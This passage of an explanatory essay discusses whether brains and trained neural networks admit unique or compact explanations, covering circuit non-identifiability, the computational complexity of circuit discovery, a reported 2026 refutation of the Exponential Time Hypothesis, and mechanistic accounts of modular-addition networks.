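The combination of settings still matters, since 98% of the versions that Prinz and colleagues simulated failed. In the network that computes 6x, w₁ can be almost any number, but once it is fixed, w₂ has only one possible value. Settings in a real circuit can compensate for each other in the same way, though many more of them are involved.

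Compensation also makes averages misleading. Suppose one animal has weights of 1 and 6 and another has 6 and 1. Both compute 6x. A researcher who averaged each weight across many such animals would get 3.5 and 3.5. A model built from those averages would compute 12.25x instead of 6x, even though every measurement was correct and no animal was unusual.

In principle, an experimenter can always settle the question for one animal by measuring its settings. But those measurements can't provide a single list of settings that explains the rhythm in all crabs, so a general explanation has to describe what the working combinations have in common. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, circuits that look identical in normal operation can also respond differently to a disturbance. For example, injecting current into one cell of a rhythmic circuit shifts the timing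 of the others by amounts that depend on how strongly the cells are connected. Two animals that have the same rhythm under the conditions tested may therefore differ under others.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

Perhaps researchers shouldn't expect a unique explanation, a possibility Méloux and colleagues discuss sympathetically. If several accounts of a network all predict what it will do and help people control it, it may not matter which one they use. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the same motions in different terms and give identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

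Whether several explanations can all be right depends on whether they make the same predictions. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of mechanics agree about every experiment, whereas the 85 circuits in the XOR network agree about a particular set of inputs when the rest of the network is removed. Suppose one circuit contains a unit that another lacks. If a researcher presents each circuit as the part of the network responsible for XOR, the two explanations suggest different results from silencing that unit in the whole network, and they can't both be right.

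The explanations no longer conflict if the researcher claims only that each of the 85 circuits is sufficient, meaning that it can do the job alone. A network can contain 85 sufficient circuits, just as a brain can have two routes for starting an eye movement. Similarly, a network might contain the intermediate signals for both XOR procedures. Much of the conflict comes from assuming that there is only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases such as "discover the circuit" from well-known interpretability papers, and the word "the" suggests that the researchers expected to find only one.

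The pragmatic reply works for modest claims and purposes. Any of the surviving explanations can be used to predict a network's answers to ordinary inputs. The reply works less well for predicting behavior in unfamiliar conditions, where explanations that agree on the tests are most likely to disagree. The nonlinear match that failed on new names is a small example. For such purposes, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, including one that would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and they recommend combining several kinds of evidence. They also allow that a unique explanation may sometimes be impossible to find.

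### Comparing explanations without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026), Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two networks work in the same way without having to explain how either one works. If a small model and a large one do, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the other.

They first make variants of each network by altering parts that have no causal role in the task, assuming this doesn't change how the network does the task. They then compare the hidden activity of the variants and the original networks. If networks 1 and 2 work in the same way, a variant of network 1 should resemble network 2 more closely than network 1 about half the time. The score is 1 when this happens half the time, and 0 when variants always more closely resemble the network they came from.

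Sun and Toneva first tried this on a case where they knew the answer. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it. Four sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They converted each program into a network and generated 100 variants of each network. Pairs of networks scored high when they ran the same program and low when they ran different ones. The score also reflected how different the programs were, since two different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while a sorting program and a counting program averaged only 0.01.

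They then applied the method to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Earlier research had found that each family used a consistent circuit for this task, but that the two circuits differed. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. But two of the Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

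These results are encouraging, but at first surprising. Braun and colleagues drew elephants in hidden activity, and if activity can take almost any form without affecting what a network does, comparing it shouldn't reveal much. The method probably works partly because nobody had deliberately rearranged the activity of these language models. Ordinary training may have kept them in the narrower range where similarity reflects the task. Comparing whole sets of variants probably helps too.

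A more serious difficulty is that researchers using the method have to know which parts they may alter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits and changed only what lay outside them. If a model contains many sufficient circuits, a part outside one of them may belong to another, and changing it could change how the model does the task. The comparison doesn't require naming an algorithm, but it still depends on someone's choice of circuit.

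## How many experiments and how much computation an explanation costs

Sun and Toneva could take their circuits from earlier papers. In a system that nobody has studied, researchers have to find the circuit first, and the number of candidates grows very quickly with the number of parts. Even where enough evidence would rule out all but one answer, collecting it might take more time than researchers have.

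The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which is very few for an animal. Suppose an experimenter could silence any set of them and learn one second later whether some behaviour had stopped. Testing every set of a given size would take this long:

| Neurons silenced together | Number of sets | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 45,451 | 13 hours |
| 3 | 4,545,100 | 53 days |
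| 4 | 339,746,225 | 11 years |
| 5 | 20,248,875,010 | 642 years |
| Any number | about 8 × 10⁹⁰ | about 3 × 10⁸³ years |

With n parts there are roughly n²/2 pairs and n³/6 triples. Computer scientists call an amount of work polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ, which doubles with every part added, as in the last row. Polynomial work can still be impractical, although by convention it usually counts as manageable. Testing all sets of five is polynomial and would take 642 years.

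### Minimal sets and smallest sets

Suppose a system of 302 parts stops working when one particular set of five is silenced, but keeps working when any other set of five or fewer is silenced. The experimenter doesn't know which set stops it.

An experimenter who silences one part after another will almost certainly see the behaviour stop at the sixth. Restoring any one of the six brings the behaviour back, so the set is minimal, meaning that no part can be dropped from it. Finding and checking this set takes about a dozen tests. But the smallest set that stops the behaviour has only five parts, and the chance that the first six parts silenced include all five is about 1 in 3.4 billion.

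Silencing fewer than five parts never stops the behaviour and silencing more than five always does, so only tests of exactly five parts can help the experimenter find the special five. Each of these tests rules out only one set, so the search takes 20 billion tests in the worst case and half that on average, however cleverly the experimenter plans it. This argument doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

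The number of tests needed grows exponentially if the special set grows with the system. Suppose the behaviour survives the loss of any set of up to half the parts, again with one exception, which is now a set of exactly half. Finding that set could take about 4 × 10⁸⁹ tests.

All this assumes that the experimenter learns only whether the behaviour stops. Someone who could also see the wiring might notice that only five parts were connected to the output, and test those first. Knowing the internal structure can therefore replace tests, but working out what it implies takes computation.

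### What NP-hardness means

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of someone at Meta trying to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a group that mathematicians call a clique. If a colleague proposes 300 names, a computer can easily check all 44,850 pairs. Finding the names is much harder, because there are far too many groups of 300 to try, and nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying them all.

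The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and the class P contains those it can also solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The clique problem and tens of thousands of others are NP-complete, and either all of them have polynomial-time methods or none does.

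NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but some method may still solve most instances quickly. A problem can also be easy despite having a huge number of candidate solutions. Ramaswamy's example is a road network, where the number of possible routes can be exponential in the number of places, yet a phone finds the shortest one almost instantly. Proving that a search is hard requires showing that no such shortcut exists.

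### Six questions about a neural circuit

Ramaswamy set out to show this for neuroscience by imagining an experimenter with better tools than any laboratory has. The experimenter has the animal's complete connectome, can record every neuron, and can stimulate or silence any set of them. Each experiment ends with a yes-or-no reading of whether the animal performed the behaviour correctly.

The questions concern sufficient circuits and vital sets. A sufficient circuit still produces the behaviour when all other neurons are silent. A vital set contains at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit, so silencing it stops the behaviour. In the earlier system that gives an output when "(A and B) or C" is true, the minimal sufficient circuits are C alone, which is the smallest, and A with B. The minimal vital sets are A with C and B with C, so no part is vital alone.

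Someone with a comprehensive understanding of a circuit, on this account, should be able to answer questions like these quickly:

1. Is there a sufficient circuit of a given size k, and if so, what is one?
2. Is there a minimal sufficient circuit of size k, and if so, what is one?
3. What is the smallest sufficient circuit?
4. Which neurons are vital on their own?
5. How many minimal vital sets of size k are there?
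6. Is there a minimal vital set of size k, and if so, what is one?

Ramaswamy proved that a polynomial-time method for any of the six would also solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The proofs use reductions, which are recipes for turning one problem into another. For the first three questions, the recipe turns a network of friends into a neural circuit. The circuit has a sensory neuron, a motor neuron whose spike counts as the behaviour, and one neuron in between for each person. Two of these middle neurons connect to each other if the two people are friends. To look for a clique of k people, the circuit follows these rules:

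1. When the sensory neuron fires, every middle neuron that is not silent fires once.
2. A middle neuron fires a second time only if at least k − 1 of the neurons connected to it fired the first time.
3. The motor neuron fires if k middle neurons fire twice. (It also fires if all the middle neurons fire at once, so the intact circuit always works.)

Suppose k is 3. Ann, Bob and Cat are all friends with each other, and Dan is friends only with Cat. If the experimenter silences Dan's neuron, each of the other three middle neurons receives two spikes and fires again, so the motor neuron fires. If the experimenter silences Ann's neuron, Cat's receives two spikes, but Bob's and Dan's receive only one each. Only Cat's neuron fires again, and the motor neuron stays silent. So three middle neurons, together with the sensory and motor neurons, form a sufficient circuit exactly when the three people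 they represent form a clique.

Anyone with a quick way to find sufficient circuits of a given size could therefore find the 300 Facebook friends. They would simulate the matching circuit, search it for a sufficient circuit of 302 neurons, and read off the names. For the sixth question, Ramaswamy starts from a different NP-complete problem, which is like choosing a small group of people that includes a member of every committee. Similarly, a vital set has to include a neuron from every sufficient circuit.

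The proof limits experiments and computation together, although the paper states its result as a number of experiments. Given enough computing time, someone who knew the wiring and the three rules for the friendship circuit could work out the answer without experimenting on animals. Ramaswamy counts planning experiments as part of the work, and notes that the result would hold even for an experimenter with an exact simulation of the nervous system. The result is therefore relevant to artificial networks, for which researchers have such a simulation.

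### More neurons than seconds

A polynomial number of experiments can also be too many to run on a living animal. Ramaswamy compared the number of neurons in nine species, from the worm to the elephant, with their average lifespans in seconds. Most have more neurons than seconds of life. A person with 86 billion neurons who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds, so even ten experiments a second would be too few to silence each neuron once. The worm lives for only two or three weeks, which at one experiment a second is long enough to test every pair of its neurons but not every triple.

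This limit applies to experiments on a single animal, which Ramaswamy considers because animals of the same species differ. Combining results from many animals would give researchers far more time, but it can mislead, since individual crabs and lobsters produce the same rhythm with differently tuned neurons. The limit hardly matters for an artificial network, because researchers can run thousands of identical copies at once.

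Some useful questions need very few experiments. Ramaswamy suggests looking for a quasi-minimal circuit, a sufficient circuit that contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. The search goes like this:

1. Put the neurons in any order.
2. Silence the first half. If the behaviour survives, silence more of them next time. If it stops, silence fewer.
3. Keep halving the remaining range until silencing the first m neurons leaves the behaviour intact, and silencing one more stops it.

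The circuit consists of all the neurons after the first m, and neuron m + 1 is the breaking point. Finding them takes about 37 experiments for 100 billion neurons.

The answer may not explain much, though. Suppose a behaviour depends only on neuron 50 of 302, and the experimenter silences the neurons in numerical order. The search ends with a circuit of 253 neurons, from 50 to 302, and correctly identifies neuron 50 as a breaking point. The other 252 neurons do nothing for the behaviour, but the search does not reveal this.

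### Circuit finding in networks with nothing hidden

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about artificial networks. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which each layer of units feeds the next. Transformers also contain these networks. They assumed that the researcher can see every weight and change any unit. They distinguished a circuit that must match the network's output on a particular input from one that must match it on every possible input.

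| Task | On one given input | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, apparently harder still |
| Find a set of at most a given size whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a set of at most a given size that produces a chosen output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a set of at most a given size that shares a unit with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
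| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | polynomial | unknown |
| Find units that respond to a concept | polynomial | unknown |

The right-hand column is worse because even checking an answer can require a hard search. A researcher can check whether a proposed circuit is sufficient for one input by running it once. To check whether it is sufficient for every input, the researcher may have to try them all, and a network with 100 on-off inputs has about 10³⁰ combinations. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look right on a test set often fail on other inputs.

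Parameterized complexity, a branch of complexity theory, studies whether a problem becomes manageable when one quantity is kept small, such as the depth of a network or the size of the circuit being sought. Suppose a network has a million units and the circuit has ten. A method that takes 2ᵏ × n steps to find a circuit of k units among n would need about a billion steps. Trying every set of ten would take something like nᵏ steps, or 10⁶⁰, counting different orders of the same ten units separately. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has a method like the first, in which the number of steps grows explosively only with the small quantity. W[1]-hard problems have no such method unless a widely held conjecture is false.

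The search for a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even if the network's depth, its largest weight, the numbers of inputs and outputs and the size of the circuit are all small at once. The network can still be very wide, so a shallow one can contain an enormous number of combinations. Settling for an approximate answer doesn't rescue the search either. Adolfi and colleagues rule out, under standard assumptions, polynomial-time methods that always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest circuit, or that can get as close to its size as one likes, along with several kinds that may sometimes fail. (A cruder guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size, isn't among the kinds they consider.)

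Some questions about a network are easier to answer. To find units that respond to a concept, a researcher runs examples with and without it, and keeps the units whose activity is above some threshold in every example with the concept and below it in every example without. The computation needed is roughly the number of examples times the computation for one run of the network. Researchers can also check whether a behaviour survives every possible ablation within a small group of units. The number of combinations doubles with each unit added to the group, so 20 units have about a million, however large the rest of the network is.

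Interpretability researchers do find circuits in reasonable time. A popular program by Arthur Conmy and colleagues goes through a network one component at a time and removes each one that barely affects the output. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the program is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, because it runs in polynomial time, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour on the test inputs and has at least one part that clearly matters, so it looks like a success. But it may contain many useless parts, fail on other inputs, or change when the program's settings change slightly. Researchers have reported all of these problems.

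That explanation fits, but the complexity results don't prove it, since a badly chosen test set or cut-off could cause the same problem. The 302-part system shows how such a method can fail unnoticed. Removing parts one at a time leaves a set of six that passes every check for unnecessary parts, so the experimenter has no reason to suspect that a set of five exists.

A minimal circuit of any size is easy to find if removing more parts can never restore a behaviour that earlier removals broke. The researcher goes through the parts once and drops each one that the behaviour doesn't need. But if a network contains units that cancel each other, as in Niels and Iván's example, this procedure can stop before the circuit is minimal. Adolfi and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a polynomial-time method always exists for such networks.

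### Whether the worst case matters

In a June 2020 decision letter to Ramaswamy, reviewers for the journal eLife called the issue extremely important but doubted that the result would persuade neuroscientists, partly because the circuits in the proofs were so abstract. Their main objection was that the proof shows only that the questions are hard for at least one circuit, and brains may contain no such circuits. They pointed out that 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, is hard only for a narrow range of formulas. They also noted that computer scientists use "in general" to mean "in the worst case", while neuroscientists take it to mean "most of the time".

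Ramaswamy's 2019 paper had already dealt with some of this. Ramaswamy said that the analysis was of the worst case, but added that the hard circuits look rather simple, since they just carry a signal from a stimulus to a response. He argued that more complicated circuits should be at least as hard to understand. The paper also addressed the objection that the wiring is unrealistic. The friendship circuit has many two-way connections and no inhibitory neurons, but adding as many inhibitory neurons and one-way connections as real tissue has doesn't make the problem easier. Replacing each connection with a small relay circuit also avoids large cliques of neurons, which brains don't seem to have. Even a circuit made of separate modules can be hard, and the proof for the question about counting vital sets uses one.

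These changes make the circuits look more like brains, but they don't show that brains are hard to understand. The difficulty comes from thresholds chosen so that the motor neuron responds only to a clique, and there was no selective pressure to build a clique problem into an animal's response to a smell. A complicated circuit may also have regularities that make it easier to search than a simple one built to be difficult.

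The reviewers asked for more realistic cases, including deep networks. They suspected that the questions would be hard there too, and wrote that proving it "would be a huge step forward". Adolfi and colleagues later proved it for the networks in their study, though again only for the worst possible weights. Training might produce weights that make circuits easier to find, for instance by creating so many sufficient circuits that a search is likely to find one. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it. They defend worst-case analysis by arguing that we know too little about trained networks to say what a typical case is. That is a good reason to start with the worst case, but they also suggest that their results capture a lower bound on the difficulty of real cases, which a worst-case proof can't establish.

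Several of the single-input problems are NP-complete, so researchers can translate them into questions about logical formulas and use existing programs to tackle them. These programs often work well in practice, although they can be very slow in the worst case.

The reviewers also objected that someone can understand a circuit without being able to answer any of the six questions. They wrote that understanding usually means having a short description of what a circuit computes and of an algorithm for computing it. Their example was a synfire chain, in which groups of neurons fire one after another, much as in the model of the zebra finch's song.

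An idealised chain of ten groups of 100 neurons suggests that the two kinds of understanding can go together. A stimulus drives the first group, each later group fires only if at least 60 neurons in the group before it fired, and the last group needs 60 active neurons to produce the behaviour. Anyone who knows these rules can answer all six questions with a little arithmetic. A sufficient circuit needs at least 60 neurons from each group, so the smallest circuit and every minimal one have exactly 600. No single neuron is vital, but silencing any 41 in one group leaves 59 and breaks the chain. The minimal vital sets therefore all have 41 members, and there are ten times as many of them as there are ways to choose 41 neurons from 100.

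Without the theory, an experimenter would face an enormous search among 1,000 neurons. Ramaswamy draws a similar lesson from synfire chains, suggesting that probing circuits without a theory may often be infeasible. But real chains have uneven connections, and someone could understand how signals travel along one without knowing its smallest sufficient circuit. The reviewers are therefore right to object to using the six questions as a test of every kind of understanding.

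### What the 2026 refutation changes

If P and NP differ, NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time methods, but some may still take less than exponential time. For example, a running time of 2 to the power √n grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Deciding whether three colours are enough for a map is NP-complete, and computer scientists have long had methods for it whose running time grows roughly like 2 to the power √n.

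The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, is a stronger conjecture that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The hypothesis is that, for some constant c greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

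In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved it false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that an internal model found on 16 October with no human input. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's method takes, apart from a polynomial factor, at most about

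2 to the power C·n·(log log n)/√(log n)

steps, where C is a constant. Both methods count the solutions as well as detecting them, and both companies had a computer check a proof in the formal language Lean. The improvement is real but extremely slow to appear. Leaving C aside, the formula divides the exponent n by less than 2 when there are a trillion variables.

The new methods don't affect NP-hardness results. They still take more than polynomial time, so they don't settle P versus NP, and the table of circuit problems doesn't change. But Ramaswamy claimed more than NP-hardness, concluding that no method can always answer the six questions with fewer than exponentially many experiments "unless P = NP". That inference was never valid, because P and NP could differ even if NP-complete problems had methods faster than exponential. For example, 3-SAT is NP-complete and now has such a method,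 but whether P equals NP is still open.

Someone could once have repaired the claim by assuming ETH, which implies that finding cliques among n people takes exponential time. ETH can no longer support the claim. A false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Computational Complexity notes, but the new method seems to refute this one too. The problem can be translated into logic with one variable for each person, a condition for each pair of strangers that excludes at least one of them, and a counter that checks the size of the group. The counter needs only a few extra variables per person, so the total number of variables stays proportional to n and the new method solves the problem in less than exponential time. The friendship circuits in Ramaswamy's proof are therefore no longer examples of exponential computation time for someone who knows how they work.

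The new method makes a circuit problem easier only if translating the problem into logic adds few variables. The translation adds too many for the travelling salesman problem, and the best methods for that problem are no faster than before. It may also add too many for many artificial networks, because a direct translation has to represent the arithmetic at every connection, and a network can have far more connections than units.

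Some claims that an explanation requires exponentially many experiments don't depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). In the 302-part system with one special set of 151, counting the possible sets shows that an experimenter who sees only whether the behaviour stops needs an exponential number of tests in the worst case. This argument doesn't cover an experimenter who can also use the wiring and recordings, as Ramaswamy's can.

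The refutation makes no difference yet to anyone looking for circuits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the programs people already use for such formulas.

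The W[1]-hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues rest on a separate conjecture, that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. ETH implies this conjecture, so the refutation of ETH removes one reason to believe it but doesn't show that it is false. The refutation also removes the argument for the more precise claim that finding k mutual friends among n people takes roughly nᵏ steps, again without showing that the claim is false.

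Researchers still use W[1]-hardness. Two weeks after the refutation, *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) proved a new W[1]-hardness result for a problem about logical formulas. It also gave a way to argue for a more precise limit without ETH. A much faster algorithm for the paper's main problem would solve 3-SAT with N variables in 2^o(N/log N) steps, which would beat even the new methods. The same approach could be tried to defend the claim that finding neural circuits takes nearly exponential time, but this would require showing that a faster search for circuits gives an equally surprising method for 3-SAT.

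## Whether a trained brain or network has a short description

A faster search for explanations helps only if there is an explanation to find. A trained network might work through a vast number of adjustments that each matter a little, so that any summary short enough to read would give wrong answers. Whether a readable explanation exists depends on how compressible the system is, meaning how much shorter a description of how it works could be than a full list of its parts and settings.

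### The argument from a complicated world

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that trained systems are very compressible. Their argument has three steps:

1. To understand a system in a meaningful way, people need a compact description of it.
2. A system as capable as a person gets most of its competence from the world, and much of the world has no compact description.
3. So the trained system has no compact description that actually works, although the rules by which it learned may have one.

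Balloons are their example of the second step. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody is born knowing this or could work it out from general principles. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know similar things about each.

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows how many rules unbeatable Go would need. Even if a game lasted 800 moves with only 100 sensible options at each, there would be 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, and a hint that ruled out half of them would be almost useless. They also expect good play to involve a long tail of rules, so a player who had learned any short list of them could still improve a lot by learning the rest. Because a brain can learn Go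 and much else, they expect it to be less compressible than a program that only plays Go.

Many neuroscientists hope for an intermediate description, like the physics of gases. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough for accurate predictions. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They accept that a rough summary might help predict something like eye movements, but not that it could do what a brain does in a complicated world.

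They therefore recommend studying how brains develop and learn. The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, which limits how complicated the inherited part can be.

### Short programs and quick ones

The number of possible games is a poor guide to whether perfect play has a short description. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With large piles the number of possible games is enormous, but a player can play perfectly by following one rule, which is to leave, whenever possible, pile sizes that have an even number of 1s in every column when written in binary.

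Go also has a short recipe for perfect play. A program can try every continuation to the end of the game and choose a move that leads to the best guaranteed result. The code would fit on a page or two, but in practice it would never finish running. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. In principle, then, its training code, the rules and a record of the random numbers used would be enough to regenerate all its weights. Go seems to lack a short description that is also quick to use.

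The balloons support the second step of the argument, but Go doesn't really, because its difficulty doesn't come from a complicated world. Go shows instead that a few simple rules can have consequences that nobody knows how to summarise.

The genome figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Six billion bits is 750 megabytes, and a study that Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that learning a language takes about 1.5 megabytes, 500 times less. They say that people know possibly megabytes about each category of object, and certainly more than a few bytes. At a megabyte each, 30,000 categories would take 30 gigabytes, or 40 times the genome's limit, but at ten bytes each they would take 300 kilobytes. Learned knowledge may well be the larger part, but these estimates vary too widely to establish that. A 750-megabyte limit also doesn't guarantee that the rules of development are short enough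 to understand.

### What a proof can rule out

Lillicrap and Kording suggested looking for a proof that some trained networks are impossible to understand. The usual tool for such a proof is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model it explains must be wrong about that model somewhere. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a correct explanation could serve as a shorter program. But the shortest program, which sets the limit, may be far shorter than the list of weights.

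Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the task. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, how probable each of the AI's outputs is. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that on average:

surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right output, given the input

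Surprise is low when the AI gives the right output a high probability. So if the task is complex and the AI does it well, a completely faithful explanation has to be long.

Suppose a network receives a list of a million names and returns their phone numbers, which are seven random digits each. A random seven-digit number takes about 23 bits to write down, so all million numbers take about 23 million bits. If the network always returns the right numbers, no complete explanation of it can be much shorter than that.

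The theorem is less informative about a network that only answers "cat" or "dog", because the right output is a single bit, though giving the network a million pictures as one input would seem to fix this. The theorem also assumes that the task is complex. For language and images this is a hypothesis, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge, because nobody can compute the relevant measure of complexity. They conclude that people should explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for a given purpose, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

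### Knowledge as stored records

It is easy to understand how a phone book works, even though its full contents have no short description. The entries are in alphabetical order, so a reader finds the name and looks across to the number. If trained networks were like this, researchers could describe a network's mechanism briefly and treat its knowledge as data that the mechanism reads.

Language models store a lot of data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which contains no patterns to exploit, and found that GPT-type models could hold about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight for another family of transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight for facts, and cites an estimate that memorising every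 fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights.

A complete account of such a model would have to include all those facts, but a person can understand how the model retrieves a fact without knowing all of them. Lillicrap and Kording themselves come close to this view when they suggest dividing a theory of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data. They hope people can understand how the brain turns the data into computation.

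The comparison with a phone book is limited because a network stores its knowledge in the same weights that do the computing. A phone book's entries are separate from the method of looking them up, so changing one number affects nothing else. This difference may not matter much for isolated facts, such as the capital of France, but it matters more for recognising a cat. Most of that skill is knowing what fur, ears and whiskers look like, and there may be no simple mechanism left without that knowledge.

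### A network that adds by going round in circles

The best-understood trained networks do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, where 3 hours after 10 is 1. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer trained to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

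The network has more than 200,000 weights. Storing the full table of answers would take about 87,000 bits, so even at 0.8 bits per weight the network had room to memorise everything. Morris and colleagues found that language models start to generalise once their memory is full, but that can't be the reason here. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change from memorising to generalising to weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training and so favours solutions with smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never generalised.

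From the weights and activity, they worked out what the network does:

1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, so adding 1 to a number moves its point k/113 of the way round.
2. It combines the two points, using the rules of trigonometry:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

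3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 only when c is correct.
4. It does all this on five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, adds up the results, and picks the c with the highest total.

One circle would be enough in theory, but the correct answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. With five equally weighted circles, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer only about 2.6, because a wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

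Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing 433 of the network's 512 middle-layer neurons with simple trigonometric formulas. This increased the network's error (a measure of how little probability it gives the right answers) by only 3% and didn't affect its accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output seriously harmed its performance, but removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) later checked the account against formal criteria and found that it met them, including two for which the original paper had given no evidence.

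A network with 200,000 weights can have a working description of a few lines, so a huge number of settings doesn't make a system incompressible. Lillicrap and Kording could reply that the task is simple, and they expect compact models in simple domains, such as the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we move our heads. The network shows that training doesn't always produce something indescribable, but it doesn't refute the claim about complicated worlds.

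Modular addition counts against the view that learning is easier to describe than the trained network. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how a simple network trained to add modulo 23 comes to use circles. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and one comes to dominate during training, usually the one that starts out strongest and with its input and output weights best aligned. The training code is short, but explaining why it produces circles takes many pages of proofs, whereas the finished mechanism can be described in four steps.

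### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and reported that some use a different procedure from Nanda and colleagues' four steps. They named the four-step procedure the Clock and the other the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in.

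The Pizza can't distinguish some sums by their midpoints. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Networks make up for this by using several circles. A Pizza network got 32.8% of the answers right when the researchers kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three. With a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

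Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as one published example of each type from Zhong and colleagues. In both types, the activity formed almost the same pizza-like disc, and they concluded that the Clock, as originally described, is possible but doesn't arise naturally.

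*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks as versions of one strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. Remainders of 3 and 10, for example, can only mean 10. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that belongs to every group. The paper reports that in most of the networks studied, the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a much bigger addition table needs only a few more circles.

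Several research groups needed several years to get this far with one of the simplest tasks anyone has studied. A compact description existed, but the first descriptions proposed were partly wrong, or right only at a certain level of detail.

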